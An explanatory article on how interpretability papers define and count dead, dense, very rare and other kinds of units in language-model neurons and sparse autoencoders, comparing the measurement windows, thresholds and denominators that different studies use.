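# How interpretability research defines dead, dense, token-level, positional and monosemantic features

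## What is being classified, and what an operational definition consists of

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. Much of the work consists of examining a network's internal units, sometimes millions of them, and sorting them into kinds. A dead unit never or almost never switches on, and a dense unit is on for a large share of all text. A token-level unit tracks which word or piece of a word is present, a positional unit tracks that word's position in the text, and a monosemantic unit responds to only one concept. Papers report how many units fall under each label, and readers compare the counts.

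To count the units in a category, researchers need an operational definition, which is a measurable test of whether a unit belongs to it. Papers use the same labels but different tests, so the same unit can count as dense in one paper but not in another.

### Neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one unit in a layer, usually a feed-forward layer (which processes each token separately), and its activation is one number in the list. Researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is well above zero.

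Some neurons are easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers examined individual neurons in recurrent networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Many other neurons respond to unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

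The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input or of the computation, such as "this text is in Korean". Each feature is represented by its own combination of neurons, so any one neuron can help represent many features. This works tolerably well as long as few features are present at once, because the combinations then seldom interfere.

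A neuron can also come to respond to several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy network with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the token with certainty when A is present and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features.

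### Sparse autoencoders and their activation rules

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller piece of machinery that researchers train on the activations of the first network. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the two steps, encoder and decoder, as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

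$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer list, $f(x)$, with one entry for each of the $M$ latents, which are the units of the hidden layer. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the entries to zero. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value and adds up the results. The sum, $\hat{x}$, should be close to $x$.

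Training reduces the error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, but this alone doesn't keep the number of active latents small, so Bricken and colleagues added a penalty proportional to the sum of the latent values. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents. One of its latents fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. No neuron in the layer responds specifically to Arabic script; the neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

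The choice of $\sigma$ settles which latents are active, and three rules dominate:

- ReLU keeps every positive value and sets the rest to zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a positive threshold, which training sets separately for each latent.

Under ReLU and JumpReLU, whether a latent is active depends only on its own value. Under TopK it also depends on the other latents, so a value of 1.2 may be among the $k$ largest on one token but not on the next. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant, BatchTopK, that selects the largest values across a whole batch of tokens during training, so some tokens get more than $k$ latents and others fewer. After training, it uses a fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest positive activation over a number of batches. A latent's activation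 record during training is therefore based on a different rule from its record in use.

Researchers can also swap the rule deliberately. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) took autoencoders trained with one rule and ran them with another, or with a different $k$. This changes which latents are active without changing the weights.

Papers agree less on vocabulary than on equations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first use "feature" for a meaningful concept that a network represents as a direction, and about a page later for a unit in the hidden layer of their SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say they use "feature, activation, neuron, and dimension interchangeably". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" for the hidden unit, while *Beyond a Bag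 of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for the real concept and "latent" for the learned direction that may or may not encode it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) likewise distinguishes latents, which the SAE learns, from features of the data.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the vehicle (the internal component) from the content (the property it stands for). The distinction matters here because most of the categories make sense for only one of the two. For example, "dead" can describe a latent but not the concept of a suspension bridge, so a count of "dead features" is a count of unused latents in a particular autoencoder.

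### Activation frequency, the histogram and L0

Suppose a researcher runs $N$ tokens through the model and the SAE, and writes $a_{i,t}=1$ if latent $i$ is active on token $t$ and 0 if it isn't. The result is a large grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each latent and a column for each token. The activation frequency of a latent is the share of ones in its row:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} a_{i,t}$$

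L0 is the average number of ones in a column, or in other words the mean number of active latents per token:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{i} a_{i,t}$$

Both count the same ones. Averaging the frequencies over all $M$ latents gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} p_i = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} a_{i,t} = \frac{L_0}{M}$$

So the mean frequency can be calculated from two numbers that usually appear in a paper's description of its set-up, whatever the latents have learned. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and in all three fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The mean frequency is therefore below 0.03% in the smallest SAE and below 0.0009% in the largest. By contrast, Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents and $k=512$, which gives a mean frequency of 512/2,048, or 25%. A latent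 with that frequency would count as dense under a 10% criterion.

The same sum limits the number of frequent latents. Because all the frequencies add up to $L_0$, fewer than $L_0/c$ latents can have a frequency above $c$. With an $L_0$ of 100, fewer than 1,000 latents can be active on more than a tenth of tokens, regardless of dictionary size.

The mean doesn't show how widely frequencies vary across latents, so researchers also draw a histogram with frequency on the horizontal axis and number of latents on the vertical. The horizontal axis is logarithmic because frequencies can range from one token in ten million to nearly one in two. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers either omit latents that never fire or place them at an arbitrary value on the left. Gao and colleagues found that the distribution of log frequency was roughly bell-shaped, while Bricken and colleagues often saw two humps,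 which in one dictionary were near $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$.

They named the right-hand hump the "high density cluster", but noted that its absolute density is very low. A latent there fires on about one token in 100,000, while a latent that is dense in the usual sense fires on more than 10% of tokens, at least ten thousand times as often. "Density" in this literature nearly always means activation frequency. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists both "latent firing frequency" and "feature density statistics" as measures of how often a latent is active.

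"Dense" is the more confusing term because it is used in three ways. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication Bricken and colleagues published alongside their paper, reported that 92% of the latents he examined were dense, meaning that a latent's direction draws on many neurons rather than one (4%) or two to ten (another 4%). A latent can be dense in this sense and still fire only once in 10,000 tokens. For example, the Arabic latent's direction puts a weight of at least 0.1 in absolute value on each of 27 neurons, but the latent is inactive on nearly all text. In a third use, Shu and colleagues warn that small positive values can lead to a "dense representation", meaning a token with many active latents, which is a full column in the grid rather than a full row.

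### Six choices in every test

A test for any of the categories specifies six things: the unit under test, what counts as active, the data, the statistic, the cut-off, and the denominator of the reported percentage. An invented example shows how much the result depends on each. The table gives the values of two latents, P and Q, on two very short texts. Each text begins with a start marker, a special token that the software adds.

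| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | start marker | The | bridge | was | built | by | the | county | in | 1931 |
| Latent P | 3.1 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text B | start marker | Ferries | still | cross | the | bay | twice | a | day | now |
| Latent P | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
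| Latent Q | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One test for "dense" takes a single latent as its unit and counts it as active when its value is above 0.5. The data are the 18 ordinary tokens, without the start markers. The statistic is the share of these tokens on which the latent is active, and the cut-off is 10%. Latent P is active only on "bridge", which is 1 token in 18, or 5.6%, so it isn't dense by this test.

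Whether a feature is dense also depends on what counts as one unit. P looks like a latent for bridges and Q like one for ferries, and a smaller dictionary might well have a single latent for ways of getting across water. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes this as feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE breaks up into narrower ones in a larger SAE. If P and Q count as one unit, that unit is active on 3 of the 18 tokens ("bridge", "Ferries" and "bay"), or 16.7%, which makes it dense.

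A researcher could instead keep P on its own and count it as active whenever its value is above zero, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* does. The weak responses to "built" and "cross" then count, and P is again at 16.7%. Weak responses are often hard to explain. Only 25% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is barely active are Arabic, compared with 98% of those on which its value is above 5. A researcher who ignores low values will therefore find that a latent is active less often and fits its explanation better.

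Thresholds above zero are also a problem because the scale of a latent's values is partly arbitrary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that shrinking the encoder's weights and enlarging the decoder's to match changes the values but not the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Templeton and colleagues address this by multiplying each value by the length of the latent's decoder direction and calling the product the activation. A threshold of zero picks out the same tokens on this scale as on the raw values, but a threshold of 0.5 may not.

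A latent's measured frequency also depends on which tokens are counted and how long the sequences are. If the start markers are put back, P is active on 3 of 20 tokens, or 15%, at the original threshold of 0.5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave out padding and start and end markers, and measure frequencies on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens. If the first token is counted, a latent that fires on the first token of every context and nowhere else would have a frequency of 1.6% in 64-token contexts and 0.1% in 1,024-token sequences.

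The statistic could instead be the share of texts in which P is active at least once. That share is one text out of two, or 50%, whereas P is active on 5.6% of tokens. Papers sometimes apply a statistic to a whole dictionary. To find out whether an autoencoder for GPT-2 small had drifted towards dense solutions, Gao and colleagues averaged the activation frequencies of its 768 densest latents, as many as there are dimensions in the activations it reconstructs. That average describes the dictionary and doesn't classify any single latent.

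The cut-off is the easiest choice to see and to change. Lowering it from 10% to 1% is enough to make P dense. The cut-off also affected which design had more high-frequency latents when Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders with Gated ones, in which one part of the encoder determines which latents are active and another determines how strongly. JumpReLU and TopK consistently had more latents active on more than 10% of tokens than Gated did. But Gated had about as many latents active on more than 1% of tokens as JumpReLU, and considerably more among the autoencoders that reconstructed the activations most faithfully.

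The choice of denominator usually changes the reported percentage without changing how P is classified. The common choices are all latents and alive latents. In the three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead, from the smallest SAE to the largest. Dividing by alive latents instead of all latents multiplies any reported share by 1.02 in the smallest and by about 2.9 in the largest, so a trend with size can appear or vanish depending on the denominator. The denominator can also change P's classification when the cut-off is a rank. If P is the seventh most frequently active latent in a dictionary of 1,000, of which 600 are dead, it is among the densest 1% of all latents (ten latents) but not among the densest 1% of alive latents (four).

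A small share of latents can also account for a much larger share of activity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that fewer than 0.06% of the latents in their dictionaries of about 131,000 were active on more than 10% of tokens. A dictionary at that ceiling would have 78 such latents. Each is active on at least one token in ten, so together they would supply an average of at least 7.8 active latents per token. With an L0 below 100, that is more than 7% of the latents active on an average token.

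## Dead latents: never active, in how much data?

Researchers can't run an autoencoder on all possible text, so they call a latent dead if it didn't fire at all during a particular stretch of data, called the window. Windows range from 100,000 tokens to about 100 million across papers.

### The windows, converted to tokens

Bricken and colleagues used two windows, one of them during training. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run, they looked for latents that hadn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps. Each step used 8,192 activation vectors, one per token, so this window is 102.4 million tokens. They then "resampled" each dead latent, meaning they reset it to point towards an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

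The other window is for the published count. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents, 168 (4.1%) were active on none of 100 million examples. Another 292 were active on fewer than one example in a million, and the team left both groups out of its later analyses. The two windows are almost equally long but measure slightly different things, because the weights change during training and are fixed afterwards. A latent that fired early in the training window and then lost the ability to fire still counts as alive in that window.

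Templeton and colleagues tested for dead latents at the end of training, on a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues adopted the same number and credit Templeton's team for it. They also use it during training, flagging a latent as dead once it has gone, typically, 10 million tokens without firing. An extra loss term, AuxK, then trains a few hundred of the flagged latents to reconstruct the error left by the active latents.

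A window given in training steps can be compared with one given in tokens only if the batch size is known. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens in most experiments, so 10 million tokens is about 76 steps. At that batch size, 12,500 steps would be about 1.6 billion tokens.

Researchers also use the word "dead" for neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined the feed-forward neurons of OPT, a family of open language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These neurons use ReLU, so "active" means "not zero". A neuron is dead if it is never active on a collection of over 20 million tokens, about four times as much data as they used in the rest of the paper. They deliberately chose varied data, including Wikipedia, Reddit comments, code, mathematics problems, legal texts, medical abstracts and proceedings of the European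 Parliament. Variety matters as much as the amount of data, because a neuron that responds only to Danish would look dead in any amount of English text.

Whether a neuron that fires only on the start marker is dead also depends on whether the marker counts as data. For many neurons, the marker accounts for most of the activations, and Voita and colleagues left it out when they searched for neurons that detect particular tokens.

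Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) use the shortest windows, in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on language, vision, protein and genomic models, and they count a latent as dead if it never fires on 100,000 held-out examples. During training, they count it as dead if it hasn't fired for 256,000 examples.

| Work | Unit | When | Window | Share dead |
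|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, resampling | latent | during training | 102.4 million tokens | (triggers a reset) |
| Bricken and colleagues, published count | latent | after training | 100 million | 4.1% of 4,096 |
| Templeton and colleagues | latent | after training | 10 million | 2%, 35% and 65% of about 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | latent | during and after training | 10 million | 7% of 16 million |
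| Voita and colleagues | neuron | in the finished model | over 20 million | over 70% in some layers of OPT-66B |
| Simon and colleagues | latent | after training | 100,000 | near 0 on GPT-2, 72% on AlphaFold3 |

### The chance of missing a rare latent

How much a tenfold difference in window matters depends on how rare the latents are. Suppose a latent has an activation frequency of $p$, and treat the tokens as independent. The chance that it doesn't fire on a given token is $1-p$, so the chance that it never fires in $N$ tokens is

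$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The exponent $pN$ is the expected number of activations in the window. The table gives the chance that a working latent never fires and so counts as dead.

| Frequency of the latent | 100,000 tokens | 10 million | 20 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
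| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 0.005% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 37% | 14% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.99% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens therefore has a 37% chance of counting as dead under the window used by Templeton and Gao, while the same latent has a 0.005% chance under Bricken's.

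A count of zero puts an upper limit on a latent's frequency. A latent that fires on a fraction $3/N$ of tokens has about a 5% chance ($e^{-3}$) of never firing in $N$ tokens. So if a latent never fires in 10 million tokens, we can be fairly confident that it fires on fewer than one token in 3.3 million. With 100 million tokens, the limit is one in 33 million.

Tokens from the same text aren't independent, so a window gives less evidence that a latent is dead than its token count suggests. A latent for an obscure topic may not fire in thousands of texts and then fire ten times in one. Suppose a latent fires on one in 10 million tokens overall, but always ten times in the same text. In 100 million tokens, we would still expect ten activations, but they would come from a single text on average. The chance of seeing no activations is then $e^{-1}$, or 37%, compared with 0.005% if they were independent.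 Sampling a few tokens from each of many texts largely avoids this problem. Bricken and colleagues did this for the 100 million tokens used for their visualisations, taking ten from each context.

For a whole dictionary, the expected number of dead latents is the sum of $e^{-p_iN}$ over all latents. To convert a death rate from one window to another, a researcher therefore needs the frequency of every latent, or at least the histogram. If each of the 292 rare latents in Bricken's dictionary fired on one token in 10 million, about 107 of them would not fire in a 10-million-token window. The dictionary would then have 275 dead latents instead of 168, and the death rate would rise from 4.1% to 6.7% with no change to the autoencoder.

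The error grows with the size of the dictionary, because larger dictionaries have latents for rarer things. Templeton and colleagues looked up how often chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occur in text resembling their training data, and checked which of them had a latent. In each of the three autoencoders, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. For the largest, with about 12 million alive, that is roughly one in 12 million. A latent that fired only at that rate would have about a 43% chance of counting as dead in a 10-million-token sample. (Many latents fire on descriptions of a thing as well as on its name, so their true frequencies are probably higher.)

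They also extrapolate that finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably require a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. But if someone tested that dictionary on 10 million tokens, there would be a 99% chance that they would declare the latent dead.

When the test triggers an intervention, the window also affects what an autoencoder can learn. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens has a 36% chance of not firing during one of Bricken's 102.4-million-token windows, and resampling would then overwrite it. If its frequency stayed the same throughout, the chance of at least one reset over the four checks would be 83%. AuxK is less disruptive because it adds a training signal instead of replacing the weights. But it starts after 10 million tokens without an activation, and it trains the latent on the current remaining error, which may be unrelated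 to the rare concept the latent represented.

### Which death rates can be compared

Shortening the window on the same data can add latents to the set counted as dead but cannot remove any. This is enough to settle some comparisons between papers without the histograms.

Bricken's 4.1% comes from 100 million tokens, and Templeton's 2% for the autoencoder with about 1 million latents comes from 10 million. Bricken's figure would be at least as high on a shorter sample, so Bricken's smaller dictionary did have the higher proportion of dead latents. Gao's 7% comes from a window a tenth as long as Bricken's, and a longer one might bring it below 4.1%, so these two figures don't show which autoencoder had proportionally more dead latents.

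Templeton and colleagues found that 65% of their latents were dead, while Gao and colleagues found 7% over the same amount of data. Templeton's dictionary had about 12 million alive latents out of 34 million. Gao's had about 15 million out of 16 million, so it had more usable latents at about half the size. Gao's lower rate isn't due to a more lenient definition of "active", since under TopK even a latent with a positive value can be inactive.

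It is harder to say why the rates differ. The Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder reads the model's middle layer and uses ReLU with a sparsity penalty, while the GPT-4 autoencoder reads a layer five-sixths of the way through the model and uses TopK. Gao and colleagues provide better evidence about causes in an experiment on a single model, GPT-2 small, with 2 million latents and $k=32$. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents were dead. Most of the improvement came from AuxK and from initialising each latent's encoder weights to point in the same direction as its decoder weights. With either or both of these changes, the number of dead latents generally fell during training, after an early spike.

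Templeton's three rates use the same model, layer, sparsity penalty and window, so the rise from 2% to 65% is real under that definition. It is less clear how much of the rise comes from latents that can never fire, because the published rates don't separate them from latents that fire too rarely to appear in 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary would have the most of these rare latents.

The figure of over 70% for dead neurons describes only the layers of OPT-66B with the most dead neurons. In every OPT model, the dead neurons are in the first half of the network, and the study describes the second half as "fully 'alive'", so fewer than half of all neurons in OPT-66B can be dead. Comparisons within the study are reliable because it used the same data and test throughout. Larger models had larger shares of dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often. The 70% is not comparable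 with Templeton's 65%, which is the share of dead latents in a sparse autoencoder, not of dead neurons in a language model.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

The window affects how many latents count as dead, but it can't account for the large differences between models when the autoencoders are trained the same way. Simon and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with identical settings (8,192 latents, $k=64$) on a range of models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Within the protein model ESM3, the rate ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

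They trace the difference to the average activation vector. In some layers, a few numbers in each activation vector are large and nearly the same for every token. Suppose one is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent that starts training with a weight of +0.01 on the large number gets a constant contribution of +10, which outweighs everything else, so the latent fires on every input. With a weight of −0.01, the contribution is −10 and the latent never fires.

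In general, let $\mu$ be the average activation vector and $w_i$ the encoder weights of latent $i$. Before training, when the biases are zero, the latent's value before the activation rule (its pre-activation) is

$$z_i = w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The term $w_i\cdot\mu$ is a shift, the same for every token. The term $w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$ is the signal, which depends on the token. When shifts are large compared with signals, most latents are either always on or always off. The ratio that measures this is

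$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each of the numbers in the activation vector.

A latent can then die in two ways. It is dead-by-ReLU if its shift is so negative that its pre-activation is not above zero on any token. It is dead-by-TopK if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest, because latents with larger positive shifts fill those $k$ places on every token.

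The predicted death rate follows in a few steps. The starting weights are a random direction of length 1 in a space of $d$ dimensions, so across latents the shifts are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt d$. For a given latent, the signals across tokens are roughly normal with standard deviation $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt d$. A test on $N$ tokens gives the latent $N$ chances to get above zero. Simon and colleagues put the limit at the shift for which one success is expected in $N$ tries, which is $C$ signal standard deviations below zero, with

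$$C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The share of latents with a shift below the limit is

$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The dimension $d$ cancels, so the same formula applies to small and large models. The death rate approaches zero as $\gamma$ does, and it approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows because half of all random directions point away from the average.

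Under TopK a latent has to beat its rivals as well as zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the bar is nearly the same for every token, and the formula becomes

$$P(\text{dead-by-TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. This covers every latent that never gets into the top $k$, including those that never rise above zero. With $k=64$ and $n=8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42 and the death rate approaches 99.2%, because the same 64 latents win every time.

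These formulas depend on the window through $C$, which is 4.26 for 100,000 tokens and 5.20 for 10 million. At $\gamma=3$, the predicted dead-by-ReLU rate is $\Phi(-4.26/3) \approx 7.8\%$ for the shorter window and $\Phi(-5.20/3) \approx 4.2\%$ for the longer. The table adds two higher values of $\gamma$ and includes the TopK predictions for $k=64$ and $n=8{,}192$.

| $\gamma$ | ReLU, 100,000 tokens | ReLU, 10 million | TopK, 100,000 tokens | TopK, 10 million |
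|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.8% | 4.2% | 84% | 75% |
| 8 | 30% | 26% | 97% | 96% |
| 15 | 39% | 36% | 98% | 98% |

Simon and colleagues describe the predictions as insensitive to the choice of $N$ because $C$ changes so slowly. That is fair for the models with the worst problems, but at $\gamma=3$ a researcher using the longer window would report little more than half as many dead-by-ReLU latents as one using the shorter window.

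They also defend the 100,000 examples by showing that measured death rates level off at about that number. This makes sense for their dictionaries, where 64 of 8,192 latents are active per token, so the average latent fires about 780 times in 100,000 tokens. The same window would be far too short for Templeton's largest autoencoder, where the mean frequency is below 0.0009% and the average latent would fire less than once.

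To test the theory, the team first made artificial activations with a single large constant dimension. Death rates rose steadily with $\gamma$, and the ReLU formula matched them closely. The team then measured initial death rates on real activations from 454 model-layer combinations across 19 models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the death rate was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK, without any fitting. These correlations depend on rescaling every token's activation vector to the same length before measuring $\gamma$. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, where lengths vary a lot between tokens, skipping this step reverses the relationship, giving a correlation of −0.61.

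In some layers of the protein models, 5–15% fewer latents were dead-by-ReLU than the formula predicts, because the signals there aren't normally distributed. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal in 100,000 tokens was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with the 4.3 expected for normally distributed data. A few extreme tokens are enough to make a latent count as alive, so the length of the window matters more in such layers than the formula implies.

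Dead latents can revive during training, but slowly. A dead latent gets no training signal of its own, so other parts of the autoencoder have to change first. In the artificial data at $\gamma=20$, latents that were dead-by-TopK revived within about 200,000 steps, as the dominant latents shrank and left room for them. Latents that were dead-by-ReLU revived only as the autoencoder's bias, a vector it subtracts from every input, gradually approached $\mu$. With the bias frozen, these latents never revived. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

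The shrinking that makes room for some latents also pushes others below zero. AuxK helps by preventing these further deaths, but it doesn't speed up the bias, which explains why it works well at moderate $\gamma$ and poorly at high $\gamma$.

Starting the bias at the average activation, known as mean-centring, removes the shift. This cut the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. The share hardly changed on GPT-2 and the Pythia language models, where $\gamma$ is low. Among the layers on which the team trained autoencoders, the one exception was in the genomic model Evo1, where 73% of latents were still dead at the start and about 58% after training. Almost all the variation in Evo1's activations lies along 4 of 4,096 directions, so only latents aligned with those four can reach the top $k$. Rescaling the activations to vary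 equally in all directions brought the rate to zero.

Centring may also have contributed to the gap between 65% and 7%. Gao and colleagues started their bias at the geometric median of the activations, a kind of average, while Templeton and colleagues' encoder subtracts no such vector. How much this matters depends on the $\gamma$ of Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, a quantity that Simon and colleagues defined only two years later. They trained autoencoders with no dead latents on every language model they tried, so centring probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

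### Wasted capacity or a rare pattern

In an autoencoder, a dead latent is usually a defect. Gao and colleagues report that large numbers of them make reconstruction substantially worse and waste computation. Simon and colleagues note that a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts. They also measured this loss of concepts on ESM3 by counting how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that identified them well. An uncentred autoencoder with 8,192 latents captured 73 concepts, while a centred one with only 2,048 captured 100. In their account, a latent that is dead from the start had a random starting direction that happened to point the wrong way, so it has not learned any feature, even a rare one.

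Voita and colleagues interpret dead neurons differently. The neurons might be unable to fire at all ("completely dead"), or they might respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. They lean towards the idea that individual neurons in early layers are dedicated to specific patterns. Early layers mostly process simple patterns such as particular words, which are few enough for a large model to have a separate neuron for many of them. In support, they note that the layers with the most dead neurons are also the layers where the other neurons fire most rarely. Many of those other neurons respond to just a few tokens.

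This is good evidence about the neurons that fire but weaker evidence about those that don't, because a layer with more neurons than it needs would also have many that never fire. The rare-pattern reading is also a strong claim. A neuron that fires on more than one token in 7 million would very probably have fired at least once in 20 million tokens. If most of the dead neurons were reserved for rare patterns, more than a third of the neurons in certain layers would respond only to patterns rarer than that. Particular three-word sequences are easily that rare, but most single tokens aren't.

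More text would help only slowly, because even with 100 million tokens, a neuron for a one-in-a-billion pattern has a 90% chance of looking dead. Pre-activations are more informative because they show how close a neuron comes to firing. Voita and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron was active, whereas Simon and colleagues also tracked each latent's highest pre-activation on any input. A neuron whose pre-activation often comes close to zero could plausibly fire on some unusual text, while one that never gets near zero is more likely to be unable to fire. However, in a layer like ESM3's layer 29, even a latent whose average pre-activation is six standard deviations below zero is alive.

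## Latents that are active very rarely

Bricken and colleagues would have liked every latent to end up either meaningful or completely dead, but many fell in between. They named these in-between latents the "ultralow density cluster", which forms the left-hand hump in their histogram, near $10^{-7}$.

The share of latents in this cluster that count as dead depends on the length of the window. About 90% of them would count as dead with a window of 1 million tokens, about 37% with 10 million, and almost none with 100 million.

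Frequency alone doesn't always separate the cluster from the other latents. In small experiments the two humps often had a clean gap between them, but they often overlapped in large dictionaries trained with a strong sparsity penalty. In those cases, Bricken and colleagues also measured each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. The dot product measures how well the direction a latent detects matches the direction it adds to the reconstruction. When all three measurements are plotted together, the more frequent latents form a clearly separate group.

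They report that almost all of the more frequent latents were interpretable and almost none of the ultralow ones were, though they call this evidence anecdotal. They left out the ultralow and dead latents, so their interpretability results for the dictionary they studied most closely cover 3,636 of 4,096 latents, or 89%. They found that more of the ultralow latents die with longer training. They call the ultralow latents "de facto dead" because a count of dead latents misses them.

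### No dead latents, but more than half of them unusable

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda describes an even larger group of rare latents. He trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents for 2 billion tokens on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. He found no dead latents, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and these formed a distinct hump in the histogram.

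These rare latents didn't seem interpretable, but six of the first eight he examined from the other hump did. The full autoencoder recovered 92% of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions, and it still recovered 91% without the rare latents.

The rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction, but their decoder directions had very little in common. Nanda compared each latent's encoder direction with the group's average using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and found that 97.5% were above 0.95. On one input that was extreme in this shared direction, 95% of the rare latents (about 9,300) fired at once, although fewer than one is active on an average token (9,800 latents times a frequency below $10^{-4}$). When he trained a second autoencoder from a different random seed, the average encoder direction of its rare latents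 had a similarity of 0.96 with the first average.

This autoencoder has a smaller share of dead latents than Bricken's (0% compared with 4.1%), but a much smaller share of usable ones. Only about 6,600 of its latents (40%) are outside the rare group, compared with 89% in Bricken's dictionary. Counting the latents outside the rare group is a better way to measure how much of the dictionary is useful than counting dead latents.

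The absence of dead latents may also be partly due to how Nanda trained the autoencoder. Every 120 million tokens, he gave new random weights to any latent with a frequency below $10^{-5}$, including any that had stopped firing. He points out that this rule also prevents the autoencoder from learning genuine features rarer than that. He suspects Bricken's more elaborate resampling might explain why their rare group was smaller.

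However, the 40% and 89% figures depend on different cut-offs, $10^{-4}$ for Nanda and $10^{-6}$ for Bricken and colleagues. The hump that Bricken and colleagues found interpretable in one of their dictionaries was near $10^{-5}$, so Nanda's cut-off would put much of it in the unusable group. His cut-off suits his own histogram but can't be carried over to another autoencoder.

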